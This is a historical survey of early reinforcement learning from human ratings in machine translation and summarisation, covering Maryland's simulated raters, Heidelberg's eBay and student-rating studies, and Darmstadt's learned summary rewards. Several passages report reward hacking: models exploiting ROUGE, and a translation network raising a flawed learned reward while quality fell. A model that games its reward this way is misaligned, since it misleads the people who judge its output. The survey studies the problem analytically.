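A third team, from the French laboratory LIMSI, fitted another small reward model to BLEU. It was a linear model that predicted a translation's score, and the team used it to choose among candidates.

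The Maryland team also tried reinforcement learning. *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (Sharaf, Feng and colleagues, 2017) reports that exploration initially lowered translation quality by about 3 BLEU points, and that quality took some 40,000 sentences to recover on the development data. Real customers would have received worse translations during that period. A programming error sent some sentences back in the wrong order, so the final test of this system was incomplete.

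### Maryland's imitation raters

Khanh Nguyen and Hal Daumé, who were both on Maryland's team for the shared task, and their colleague Jordan Boyd-Graber thought the simulations were too easy. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, points out that earlier bandit work assumed the score a system receives is exactly the score it should maximise. Human raters, however, give coarse marks, disagree with one another, and can be consistently harsh or generous. They built a learning algorithm and distorted BLEU in these ways to test how much distortion the algorithm could withstand.

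They first tried the critic from Montréal, which predicts a value for every possible next word. It failed, because it depends on the reference translation and on a reward after each word, and a user supplies neither. They turned to advantage actor-critic, a 2016 algorithm whose critic makes only one prediction at each position:

1. The translation network samples a whole translation, word by word.
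2. The rater, real or simulated, gives it a score $R$.
3. At each position, the critic predicts the final score $V$ from the source sentence and the words so far.
4. The network makes the next word more probable if $R - V$ is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the difference.
5. The critic adjusts its predictions to bring them closer to $R$.

If the critic predicts 0.35 and the translation scores 0.50, the word gets credit for the extra 0.15. If the translation scores 0.20, the word becomes less likely. Subtracting the critic's prediction is a finer version of subtracting the average reward, because the prediction depends on the sentence. Every update still needs a new score from the rater, so the critic is not a reward model in the RLHF sense.

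The network first learned from reference translations of TED talks and then made one pass over the feedback data. The Maryland researchers measured the change with per-sentence BLEU, the average score of the translations that the network sampled while learning, and held-out BLEU, the score of its most probable translations of new text. For comparison, they gave the network one more pass of ordinary training on the reference translations for the same data.

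| | Per-sentence gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| German–English, simulated ratings | 2.82 | 1.82 |
| German–English, references | 0.07 | 1.48 |
| Chinese–English, simulated ratings | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| Chinese–English, references | 0.36 | 1.18 |

The first column overstates the benefit of the ratings. Over 95% of the feedback sentences had already occurred in the network's earlier training, so the gain there is mostly improvement on familiar material. Sampling may also have added to the gain. A network that gives more probability to its most likely words will sample fewer unlikely ones, so its average score can rise even if its top-ranked translation stays the same. Choshen and colleagues raised a similar suspicion about training on automatic scores. Consistent with this, ratings raised per-sentence BLEU by 7.07 but held-out BLEU by only 1.61 for a German–English network with very little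 earlier training, while references raised held-out BLEU by 3.94. The held-out gains are safer evidence, and they show that training on a score alone can improve translation, though not consistently more than training on references does.

### Coarse, noisy and skewed scores

The Maryland researchers made scores coarse by rounding them to a few levels. With six levels, 0.27 becomes 0.2 and 0.38 becomes 0.4. The networks did as well with six or more levels as with exact scores. With only two levels, 0 and 1, the networks still improved by at least a point.

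For noise, they used 7,200 translated sentences from a translation evaluation, each with marks from several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They took the average mark $s$, on a scale from 0 to 100, as the true quality and measured how far individual marks strayed from it. Raters agreed about very good and very bad translations and differed widely about middling ones. Two straight lines describe the standard deviation:

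$$\sigma(s) = \begin{cases} 0.64s - 0.02 & \text{if } s < 50\\ 67 - 0.67s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This gives about 19 for a translation with an average of 30, about 34 at 50, and only 7 at 90. A translation with an average of 50 could easily receive 20 or 80. The researchers then added random errors of this size to BLEU. The gain in per-sentence BLEU fell by about 30% for both language pairs, to roughly 2.0 points for German–English and 0.8 for Chinese–English. Noise with a fifth of that variance did not reduce the gain.

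Real users' ratings may well be noisier than the simulated ones. The paper describes the noise as that of experts, but the human ratings came from non-experts, who also had a reference translation to compare with. Users of a translation service would not have one.

To simulate harsh and generous raters, the researchers raised the score to a power. The fourth power turns 0.3 into 0.008, and the fourth root turns it into 0.74. Most settings preserved at least 90% of the gain. The harshest setting cut the gain by 35% for Chinese–English, since nearly every translation then scored close to zero.

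Here a translation paper treats human feedback as an imperfect measure of what the researchers want, which is a central concern of alignment. But the distortions it studies are mild. Random errors average out over many ratings, and a harsh rater still prefers the better translation. None of the three distortions makes a particular kind of bad translation reliably score well, whereas Salesforce's summariser learned to produce poor summaries that scored well on ROUGE. The experiment measured how well the network learns from poor ratings, but it could not have revealed a network that exploits them.

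### "Reinforcement learning from human feedback"

In their abstract, the Maryland researchers call translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback". The paper came out in July 2017, and the phrase was in the abstract by that November at the latest. To a reader today, it looks like an early reference to RLHF.

The Maryland researchers did not treat the phrase as a technical term. They didn't define it, abbreviate it or cite a source for it. The abstract then describes users who give "quick, dirty ratings", and in context the phrase means reinforcement learning in which people supply the reward. This meaning is broader than that of RLHF now, since it doesn't require a reward model.

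The idea was also well established. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* calls reinforcement learning the "de facto standard" for learning from human ratings. It cites work on a virtual assistant from 2001, a voice-trained robot from 2010 and a prosthetic arm from 2011. Its reference list includes *Reinforcement learning with human teachers* (2006) and a 2014 report on learning "from discrete human feedback". Anyone who knew this literature could have put the phrase together without borrowing it. These titles do not show who first used the exact words, and the Maryland paper does not claim to be the first.

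Translation researchers had not settled on a name for the problem either. Those at Heidelberg mostly wrote of "bandit" or "weak" feedback, and the shared task paper gives reinforcement learning as another name.

The phrase is therefore evidence that the Maryland and OpenAI work was similar, since by 2017 translation researchers had recognised their problem as one of learning from people's ratings. It is not evidence that either group took the idea from the other. Christiano and colleagues had published their work on Atari games and simulated robots in June 2017, with "human preferences" in the title. The Maryland paper does not cite it. Because the two appeared only a month apart, this is weak evidence of independent work, but that is still the simplest explanation. The phrase also does not show that the Maryland researchers thought of their work as alignment, because they took it to describe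 a source of reward and not a safety problem.

### Purpose, funding and citations

The Maryland researchers said they wanted to cut the cost of data. Ratings cost less than translations because a bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than they can write one, and non-experts charge even less. Some ratings are free, and the paper reproduces a Facebook form on which users can give a translation one to five stars. The researchers hoped cheaper data would help with languages that developers had ignored.

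The Heidelberg researchers gave the same reason and added personalisation as another. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler wanted "to directly adapt the model to the users' needs", meaning that translations should suit the user's purpose and subject. They tested this by moving from parliamentary text to news and TED talks.

The German research foundation (DFG) funded all of the Heidelberg papers, from Sokolov and colleagues (2015) to the shared task. The 2015 grant was titled "Grounding Statistical Machine Translation in Perception and Action". From 2016 the papers also acknowledge a cooperation grant from Amazon's German development centre, where Sokolov had taken a job. Amazon supplied the data and engineering for the shared task and paid its running costs. It also funded the Maryland group through an award, and it stood to gain from better translation of its product descriptions. No AI safety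 organisation appears among the funders.

The citations point to the same community. The Heidelberg group cited a 2015 paper by Daumé and colleagues on learning from partial feedback. The Maryland group named Heidelberg's neural paper as the closest to its own, and Lawrence cited the Maryland group in turn. Nguyen picked the example sentences for the organisers' account of the shared task. Neither group discusses safety research. Heidelberg's two papers from July 2017, one on logs and one on the shared task, do not cite Christiano and colleagues, and neither does Maryland's. The papers from 2015 and 2016 came too early to cite that work.

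In these papers "alignment" means word alignment. "Risk" appears more often, usually in the statistical sense of expected loss. When Lawrence and colleagues call commercial translation systems "risk-averse", they mean that companies want to avoid showing customers bad translations.

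## Translation from real users and raters, 2018

In 2018 the Heidelberg group published two studies that replaced the simulated user with real people. One used records of eBay's customers, whose star ratings turned out to be useless for training. Because of that failure, the group asked students in Heidelberg to judge translations under controlled conditions and trained a reward model on their answers.

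### Star ratings on eBay

Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site saw product titles that eBay's system had translated from English. Moving the mouse over a title showed the original, along with five stars and an invitation to rate the translation. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) worked with about 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles. They averaged the ratings for each title, and half of the titles had an average of five stars.

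To check the shoppers' star ratings, the researchers asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the titles on the same scale. The experts hardly agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' κ was 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure may understate their agreement because it ignores the order of the ratings, so a 4 against a 5 counts as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. But the experts' average ratings also had no correlation with the shoppers' (ρ = −0.05), and ρ does take order into account. Three other annotators, asked only whether they agreed with a shopper's rating, accepted 42.3% of 2,000 ratings. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones.

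Kreutzer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Nobody had told the shoppers what the stars meant. Shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the product or the whole purchase, and some may have given false ratings on purpose. The experts were sometimes too generous, though. One title offered three varieties of bean seed, including "Purple King". The translation left "Bean Bush" in English and attached "King" to the wrong variety, yet experts gave it 4.66 on average. Shoppers gave it 1, which is harsh, but the translation did have real errors.

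The researchers then trained a neural network directly on the shoppers' ratings, using the methods that Lawrence and colleagues had developed for logs. Its score fell from 28.38 BLEU to 28.19. Training on ratings shuffled at random among the translations also gave 28.19, so for this network the real ratings were no better than noise.

The researchers also trained a reward model to predict the stars. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the real ratings, whereas the same kind of model reached 0.88 when predicting BLEU. Training the translation system with this reward model left BLEU almost unchanged at 28.41. The translation edit rate, which counts the corrections needed to turn an output into the reference, worsened from 57.58 to 64.25. Yet the model's predicted reward for the translations rose by 1.49 points from 53.93.

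Kreutzer and colleagues explain that the reward model "largely over-estimates the translation quality of translations with major faults", and conclude that optimising towards this signal directly is not desirable. Salesforce's summariser had exploited ROUGE in a similar way, but here the network exploited a learned model of people's judgements. The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to reduce this danger. Kreutzer and colleagues treated the problem as a sign of bad data, which was reasonable given how poor the reward model was.

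A control experiment supports their diagnosis. With simulated ratings of product titles, the same two methods reached 30.19 and 31.11 BLEU, so the methods could work when the ratings were reliable.

The researchers also tried a simpler way to use the stars, keeping only the five-star translations and training on them as if they were references. This reached 34.35 BLEU, a gain of about six points. But a random selection of the same size reached 34.16, and using every translation, whatever its rating, reached 34.47. The differences between these three results are not statistically significant, so the experiment detected no benefit from the stars. The network had never seen product titles before, and in all three cases it was learning to translate them by copying eBay's existing system.

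### How a click became a reward

eBay also had records of what shoppers searched for and clicked on. A click is not a score, and the way the researchers obtained one from it is indirect:

1. A shopper types a query in Spanish, such as *candado bicicleta* (bicycle padlock).
2. eBay's system translates the query into English, finds matching products, and translates their titles into Spanish.
3. The shopper clicks on one of the titles. The log stores the query, its English translation, the English title and the Spanish title.
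4. The researchers score the Spanish title by how many of the query's words it contains.

In this example, the system translated *candado* as "lock" and later translated "lock" back as *cerradura*, another Spanish word for it. The title contains *bicicleta* but not *candado*, so it scores 0.5. Kreutzer and colleagues reasoned that people who search really want to find something, and will probably be happier with a title that uses their own words for it.

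The click therefore only selects which titles enter the data. The reward comes from the query. In the paper's notation, $\text{match}(w, q)$ is 1 if the word $w$ occurs in the query $q$ and 0 otherwise, and the score of a translation $y$ with $T$ words is

$$\text{recall}(y, q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{match}(y_t, q)$$

The formula doesn't quite fit the example. The translated title has 16 words, and *bicicleta* occurs in it twice, so dividing by $T$ gives 2/16, or 0.125, rather than the reported 0.5. The researchers evidently meant the share of the *query's* words that appear in the title, which is 0.5 here and fits their use of "recall = 1" for titles that contain every query word.

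Errors in search or in translating the query could corrupt the reward, so the researchers discarded cases where the query was the same in both languages or where more than 90% of the translated query's words were missing from the English title. This left 164,065 records, 15% of the original collection.

In training, the researchers rewarded the network for each word that matched the query, allowing for small differences in spelling because shoppers make typing errors. They also kept maximum likelihood training on the logged translations as part of the objective, because without it the network would have learned to write only the query words. So they foresaw that the network could game this reward, and used much the same remedy as Paulus and colleagues.

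| Training | BLEU | Query words in the title |
|---|---|---|
| None on product titles | 28.38 | 45.96% |
| Logged translations, no query reward | 34.39 | 63.21% |
| Logged translations with query reward | 34.52 | 68.12% |

Training with the query reward raised BLEU by 6.1 points and query recall by 22 points over the starting network. (The paper's text gives the recall gain as 12 points, which does not match its table.) Most of the improvement came from copying eBay's translations, as it had with the star ratings. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, in which the query reward adds 0.13 BLEU points and about five points of recall. The edit rate also fell by about one point.

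The training rewarded recall, so a rise in recall is less impressive than a rise in an independent measure. Still, the network's recall was higher than the 65.33% of the logged eBay translations it was copying, so it must have learned something from the queries.

The examples show both gains and losses. For a set of make-up brushes, the network switched to *brochas*, the word shoppers had used in their searches. In the same title, it translated "foundation" as *fundación*, which means an institution, not a cosmetic. For a set of shoe boxes for men and women, it picked up the word *para* ("for") from the query but omitted the reference to women.

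### Ratings against comparisons

The Heidelberg group suspected that unreliable raters were why the eBay ratings had failed. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked how to collect judgements that people would agree on, and whether better agreement led to better translation.

The researchers took 400 German sentences from TED talks and translated each into English with two systems, one general and one adapted to TED talks. Sixteen students rated the resulting 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen others saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one, or stated no preference. The students were fluent in both languages and, like users of a translation service, had no reference translation. The researchers showed them a quarter of the material twice to test whether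 each student's judgments were consistent.

The measure here was Krippendorff's α. Like the κ from eBay, it runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, but it takes the order of the ratings into account, so the two are not directly comparable.

| | Agreement between raters (α) | Agreement with oneself (mean α) |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Standardised ratings | 0.28 | 0.40 |
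| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Standardising a rating means subtracting the rater's own average and dividing by the rater's own standard deviation. Suppose a harsh student gives 2 on average and a generous one gives 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A 3 from the harsh student and a 5 from the generous one both become +1. Correcting for such habits, which the Maryland researchers had only simulated, raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.28. Comparisons have no equivalent correction.

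Students who made comparisons agreed with one another about as much as students who gave ratings. This was surprising, because Sokolov and colleagues had followed Thurstone in expecting people to find comparisons easier. The students did find comparing slightly easier, giving it 5.69 and rating 4.8 on a scale where 10 means very easy. They were also more consistent with themselves when comparing, although the difference was not statistically significant.

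One explanation is that translations are hard to compare when they are similar and both contain errors. A student who states no preference also cannot show whether both are good or both are bad. The result is more striking because the researchers had picked pairs with a large difference in quality, as measured by an automatic score, which should have made comparing easier.

Excluding inconsistent students improved agreement for both methods, with α reaching 0.51 for standardised ratings from the eight most consistent raters and 0.39 for comparisons from the five most consistent students. When the researchers instead removed the translations that had caused the most disagreement, comparisons had a slightly higher α than ratings, at 0.35 against 0.32. So the study doesn't show that either method is always more reliable.

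### The reward estimator and its two losses

Eight hundred translations are very few for a network that normally trains on millions of sentences, so the researchers trained a reward estimator, their name for a reward model, to predict how the students would have judged translations they never saw. This neural network took a German sentence and its English translation as input and produced a single number.

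They trained one version on the ratings and another on the comparisons. Each needed its own loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For ratings, the researchers standardised the scores, averaged them over the students and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. The loss was the mean squared error,

$$L_{\text{ratings}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \hat r_i)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the students' score for translation $i$ and $\hat r_i$ the estimator's prediction. A prediction of 0.6 for a translation with a score of 0.8 contributes 0.04.

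For comparisons, the estimator gives each translation a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a predicted probability $\hat P$ that a person prefers one to the other. The loss measures how far this is from $Q$, the share of students who really preferred it:

$$L_{\text{pairs}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Q(A_i \succ B_i)\log \hat P(A_i \succ B_i) + Q(B_i \succ A_i)\log \hat P(B_i \succ A_i)\right]$$

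Suppose 70% of the students prefer $A$ and 30% prefer $B$. If the estimator scores them 1 and 0, it predicts a 73% preference for $A$, and the loss is 0.613, close to the minimum of 0.611. Equal scores give a loss of 0.693, and reversing the scores to 0 and 1 gives 1.013. Training therefore pushes the gap between the scores towards one that matches the students' preferences.

Even with a reward model, 800 translations were too few. To stop the reward model from memorising them, the researchers added 90,000 translations of other material, scored by BLEU against reference translations instead of by people. At each training step they drew a batch from this material with a probability of 0.8, so most of the reward model's training data was simulated feedback.

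They tested the estimators on 1,314 new translations by comparing the predictions with the edit rate. A good estimator should give high rewards to translations that need few edits, so the correlation should be strongly negative. It was −0.22 for the estimator trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons, both of which are weak. The edit rate is an automatic measure, so the test doesn't establish how well the estimators predicted people's judgements.

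### What the learned reward achieved

Finally, the researchers trained the general translation network by policy gradient, using rewards from the estimator. The network sampled five translations of each sentence. The researchers lowered the sampling temperature to 0.5 to keep these close to translations the network already gave high probability, and so avoid ones far outside what the estimator had learned to score. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each possible next word and rescales the results to sum to one, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31.

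RLHF uses the KL penalty partly for the same purpose. A low temperature makes unusual samples rarer at each step but, unlike the KL penalty, it does not measure how far the network has drifted from its starting point, so it cannot penalise that drift.

| Feedback on TED translations | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| Students' ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward estimator with comparisons | 27.8 |
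| Reward estimator with ratings | 28.1 |
| Unlimited simulated scores | 32.5 |

The ratings did better than the comparisons, and Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that ratings are easier to learn from and better suited to reinforcement learning. Estimators that used BLEU in place of the students' judgements gave almost the same results, 28.2 and 27.8, which suggests the judgements were about as useful as BLEU scores for the same translations.

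The students' contribution is less clear because the researchers report no estimator that learned only from the 90,000 translations with BLEU scores. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 1.1-point gain came from human judgement rather than from the additional data. Restricting the ratings to the eight most consistent students left BLEU at 28.1. The evidence that more reliable feedback produces better translation comes mainly from the contrast with eBay, where the users, texts and languages were all different.

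The researchers also measured success only with automatic scores. They did not ask anyone whether the final translations were better.

With those reservations, the study contains the core of all three steps of the RLHF recipe. It differs mainly in having no KL penalty and in using a fixed set of judgements collected before training. It resembles RLHF more closely than any of the Heidelberg or Maryland work of the preceding years.

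### Cheap feedback, lectures and online shops

The purpose was the same as in the simulations. Kreutzer and colleagues wrote of a "gold mine of cheap and abundant" feedback at eBay. In the reliability study, Kreutzer and colleagues valued judgements because they are "fast and cheap to elicit from non-professionals". Kreutzer (2020) opened her doctoral thesis by asking how to tell a translation model to fix a wrong translation.

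The search reward is harder to classify. A system that tries to infer from a query what the shopper wants fits the broad definition of alignment. But the researchers presented the reward as a cheaper and more reliable training signal for a shopping site, and did not connect it to any wider problem of getting machines to do what people intend.

Kreutzer did the eBay work as an intern there. Both papers acknowledge grant RI 2221/4-1 from the German Research Foundation (DFG), and the reliability study also acknowledges an internship programme at Heidelberg University. The grant appears to be for *Auto-Adaptive Learning from Weak Feedback for Interactive Lecture Translation*, a project that Riezler led from 2017. The DFG's page for the project does not give the grant number, but the DFG's closing summary, *Adaptives Lernen von schwachem Feedback in interaktiver Vorlesungsübersetzung*, lists the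 reliability study among the project's publications.

The project was meant to make machine translation usable for university lectures. The usual method would have been to ask people to correct the system's output, which takes time and a good command of both languages. The DFG describes the main goal as finding ways to learn from weaker feedback, such as partial corrections or judgements of quality. It also describes a trade-off between feedback that is easy for people to give and feedback that a machine can learn from, which is the subject of the reliability study. Heidelberg University's *Auto-Adaptive Learning from Weak Feedback for Interactive Lecture Translation* gives the high cost of professional translators as the reason for the project, and again compares it to advertising. Three other German universities had parallel projects on lectures, according to Heidelberg University's *New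 DFG-funded project on Interactive Lecture Translation* (2017).

None of these descriptions mentions AI safety. The summary of Riezler's previous project, the DFG's *Handlungs- und perzeptionsbezogenes Lernen für Statistische Maschinelle Übersetzung*, includes the phrase "safe and stable response-based learning in commercial settings", but "safe" there refers to learning from logs, so that a company can update its system without experimenting on customers.

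Both papers appeared at computational linguistics conferences. The eBay study was in the industry track of the North American conference, the first such track in that family of conferences. NAACL asked in its *Call for Papers* that submissions without a deployed system have "clear applications to industry". The programme, reproduced in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *NAACL HLT 2018* (2018), lists the study first in a session on machine translation, before a paper on making translation software faster. The track also had an ethics panel on bias in language systems and its social consequences. Kreutzer and colleagues presented the reliability study a month later at the field's main conference, in Melbourne.

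### Borrowing a formula from safety researchers

The eBay paper cites no safety research. The reliability study cites one paper with a safety motive, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), whose experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. The Heidelberg researchers based their comparison loss on it, introducing the loss with the words "Following Christiano et al. (2017)". The two formulas are nearly identical and share much of their notation. The difference is that Christiano's team added up the predicted rewards over a short video clip, while the Heidelberg group gave one score to a whole translation.

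Here an idea went from safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind into translation, about a year after they had published it, so ideas did not move only from translation to AI safety. The evidence is unusually good because the translation researchers name their source where they use the idea. Translation research may also have influenced OpenAI's researchers, depending on what they read and cited.

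The Heidelberg researchers borrowed little from Christiano and colleagues. The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952, and they also cite the original article. They had trained translation systems on simulated comparisons since 2016, and Lawrence and colleagues had already used a reward model in 2017. Christiano and colleagues supplied a way to combine these, by fitting a neural reward model to people's comparisons. In the reliability study, this method gave worse translations than fitting the model to ratings, which uses ordinary regression and did not depend on safety research.

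Researchers can use a formula without sharing the aim for which it was devised. The Heidelberg researchers also took their measure of agreement from a textbook on content analysis, and part of their reward estimator's design from a network for classifying sentences, but this does not make their work content analysis. Christiano and colleagues connect their method with concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems". The Heidelberg researchers cite that work without repeating those concerns. They list it with earlier research on learning a reward function from people, and object that none of that research had studied how reliable the people were.

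By 2018 the group was using a paper that described the alignment problem on its first page, so its silence about the problem is slightly more significant than it would have been in 2015.

Some of the aims overlapped. Christiano and colleagues wanted non-experts to be able to teach a system without spending much time on it, and the Heidelberg researchers wanted the same for people who were not professional translators. Their aim was to improve translation where reference translations were scarce. Christiano's team also wanted to use feedback for tasks where nobody could write down the right goal, because a system that optimises the wrong goal may do something its designers never wanted.

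## Summarisation from human judgements, 2018 to 2019

The Heidelberg group trained one reward model for all readers and texts. Readers of summaries differ more in what they want than readers of translations, so in 2018 researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt began learning a separate reward for each reader. In September 2019 they and colleagues published a single reward model trained on crowdworkers' ratings, fifteen days before researchers at OpenAI published a similar one.

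### A reward for one reader

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL*, described a system that summarises a set of news articles on one topic in about 100 words, using sentences picked from the articles. Most such systems learn from human-written summaries, which are expensive to produce. APRIL (Active Preference ReInforcement Learning) learns from a reader's judgements of which of two summaries is better. A 2012 robotics algorithm has the same name.

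*Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019), the longer version of the work, explains why the system starts afresh for each reader and each set of articles. The fact that Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy belongs in a summary of the assassination, but matters less in one about Kennedy's childhood. A reader who knows little about the assassination may also need that fact more than someone who has studied its politics for years.

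Learning for one reader means learning from very few answers. Heidelberg's French–English system had needed 115,000 comparisons, and nobody will make that many for one summary. Gao and colleagues saw two causes. Heidelberg's method used each answer for a single update and then discarded it. It also favoured pairs of very different quality, which quickly separates good summaries from bad ones but is a slow way to find the best. APRIL therefore has two stages, and only the first involves the reader:

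1. The system assembles 5,000 candidate summaries by picking sentences at random.
2. The reader chooses between two of them. In each later round the system keeps the newer of the two and adds another that is as different from it as possible. Ten rounds therefore require the reader to read eleven summaries.
3. A Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into scores, and the scores rank all the candidates.
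4. In the second stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm builds summaries sentence by sentence. For each finished summary, its reward is the number of candidates that the scores place lower. It repeats this 3,000 times.

The algorithm can thus practise thousands of times on ten answers, which is the same saving that a reward model brings to RLHF.

Ten answers are still not much to learn from, so the score of a summary $y$ has two parts:

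$$\hat U(y) = (1-\beta)\,h(y) + \beta\, w \cdot \phi(y)$$

The first part, $h$, is a ready-made formula that rewards coverage of the articles and penalises repetition. The second part scores the word pairs in the summary, represented by the features $\phi$, using weights $w$ learned from the reader's answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, the two parts count equally. When Gao and colleagues left out $h$ in the 2018 experiments, no version of the system beat the formula alone after ten answers. With that few answers, the reader is adjusting the formula's standard for a good summary more than defining a new one.

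Most of the tests used simulated readers who preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE scores but sometimes chose wrongly. To make the errors realistic, Gao and colleagues used ROUGE to rate the quality of summaries from 0 to 10, then asked twelve people to choose between them. The choices fitted the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in quality divided by 2.14.

For summaries with scores of 5.02 and 3.99, the formula gives a probability of 0.62 that a reader prefers the first, and seven of the twelve readers did. For scores of 6.52 and 1.46, it gives 0.91, and all twelve chose the first. The formula treats every departure from ROUGE as an error, which fits poorly with the system's premise that readers want different things.

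Ten answers from a simulated reader of this kind raised ROUGE-1 on one benchmark from 0.325 to 0.339, and a hundred raised it to 0.357. A hundred answers raised the Heidelberg method's score from 0.323 to 0.325, though its designers did not mean it to learn from so few.

Seven real readers then used APRIL for ten rounds on each of three topics and compared each resulting summary with the one the system would have produced without their help. They preferred the new summary in 15 of 21 cases. On the third topic, John Lennon, four of the seven preferred the new summaries even though those scored lower on ROUGE on average. The system might have learned something from their answers that ROUGE does not measure, but a four-to-three split is very weak evidence for this.

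### A shared reward, taught by ROUGE

*Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) introduced RELIS, a method that does not need a reader's feedback each time it summarises new articles. RELIS learns one reward function in advance from many sets of articles, then trains a new summariser against it for each new set. The judgements used to learn the reward function could have come from people, but in the experiments they came from ROUGE. Unlike ROUGE, the learned function needed no reference summary once trained. Learning the function took about two seconds per set of articles, compared with 810 seconds for a neural system with broadly similar ROUGE scores.

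The paper also proves a guarantee. Rank all $n$ possible summaries so that the best has rank $n$. Suppose the learned ranking misplaces no summary by more than $\epsilon$ places, and the trained summariser falls short of the top of that ranking by at most $\delta$ places on average. Then the expected true rank of its summaries is at least

$$n - \delta - \epsilon$$

With 100 possible summaries, $\epsilon = 5$ and $\delta = 2$, the expected rank is at least 93.

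The guarantee is weak because it depends on $\epsilon$, the largest error on any summary. If a reward function is accurate almost everywhere but ranks one terrible summary first, $\epsilon$ is nearly $n$ and the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Errors of this kind had let networks exploit ROUGE at Salesforce and learned star ratings at eBay.

### ROUGE on single summaries

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues trained a reward function on human ratings. The ratings came from a 2018 study of automatic metrics by Arun Chaganty and colleagues, which covered 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Each article had one summary written by a person and four by machines. Two of the four machines were Salesforce's, one trained by maximum likelihood alone and the other by the mixture with ROUGE. Five crowdworkers rated the overall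 quality of each summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1, and Böhm and colleagues used the average.

The ratings had a correlation of only 0.29 with ROUGE-1, and none of the other eleven automatic measures they tried exceeded 0.33. They also checked how well each measure picked out good summaries, meaning those with an average rating of at least 0.5 that were among the best two of their five. Only 39% of the summaries ROUGE-1 picked were good, and it picked 43% of all the good ones.

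Earlier studies had found that ROUGE ranks whole summarisation systems reliably. It can do so even if it scores single summaries inaccurately, because averaging over many articles cancels the errors. Reinforcement learning, however, uses the score of each summary as a reward, and Böhm and colleagues argue that the inaccurate scores "severely" mislead it.

A low correlation does not prove that by itself, because the Maryland simulations had shown that a network can learn from very noisy scores if the errors are random. Noise in the crowdworkers' ratings will also have lowered the 0.29 somewhat. Systematic error, such as ROUGE's failure to penalise the sentence fragments in Salesforce's summaries, is a more serious problem because a network can learn to exploit it.

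### Learning the reward from ratings

The best of the new reward models used BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large amount of ordinary text. BERT converted the article and the summary into two lists of numbers, and a small network computed a reward from them. Böhm and colleagues trained only the small network, because 2,500 summaries were too few to adjust BERT itself.

They tried two losses. The first was the mean squared error between the predicted and actual ratings, as in the Heidelberg work. For the second, they converted the ratings into preferences. Five summaries of an article form ten pairs, and they used the pairs whose average ratings differed. The loss for each pair is the one the Heidelberg group used for comparisons, except that it treats the summary with the higher average as if every rater had preferred it.

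This conversion loses information. A summary rated 0.6 counts as better than one rated 0.4 in just the same way as a summary rated 1 counts as better than one rated −1. The preference loss nevertheless did slightly better:

| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Picks that were good | Good summaries found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 39% | 43% |
| Best reward model without BERT | 0.396 | 50% | 55% |
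| BERT, squared error | 0.487 | 54% | 60% |
| BERT, preference loss | 0.505 | 56% | 61% |

The Heidelberg group had found that ratings worked better than comparisons. That doesn't conflict with the result from Böhm and colleagues, because the Heidelberg group had asked different people for ratings and for comparisons, while Böhm and colleagues had only ratings and changed the formula.

Unlike ROUGE, the learned rewards did not use a reference summary, so outperforming ROUGE was an achievement. But about half of the improvement in correlation depended on BERT, and even the best model was wrong on 44% of the summaries it picked as good.

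### What readers made of the summaries

Böhm and colleagues used the BERT reward to train two summarisers. The first, an improved version of APRIL's second stage, picks whole sentences and is trained afresh for each article. They gave it a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that it picked, and chose the size of the bonus by reading trial summaries themselves. Some of the human judgement used in training therefore came directly from the researchers rather than through the reward model.

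Five people used a scale of 1 to 3 to rate its summaries of 30 articles and those of two earlier systems trained on ROUGE. The ROUGE scores in the table come from the full test set of 11,490 articles.

| System | ROUGE-1 | Average rating | Articles on which it rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 39.6 | 2.52 | 70.0% |
| Refresh | 40.0 | 2.27 | 33.3% |
| ExtAbsRL, sentence-picking version | 41.5 | 1.66 | 6.7% |

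The last column adds up to more than 100%, presumably because of ties. The raters ranked the three systems in the opposite order to ROUGE. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the reward, since the systems also differ in design. ExtAbsRL produced longer summaries, which tends to raise ROUGE, and four of its 30 summaries contained redundant sentences, which the raters disliked.

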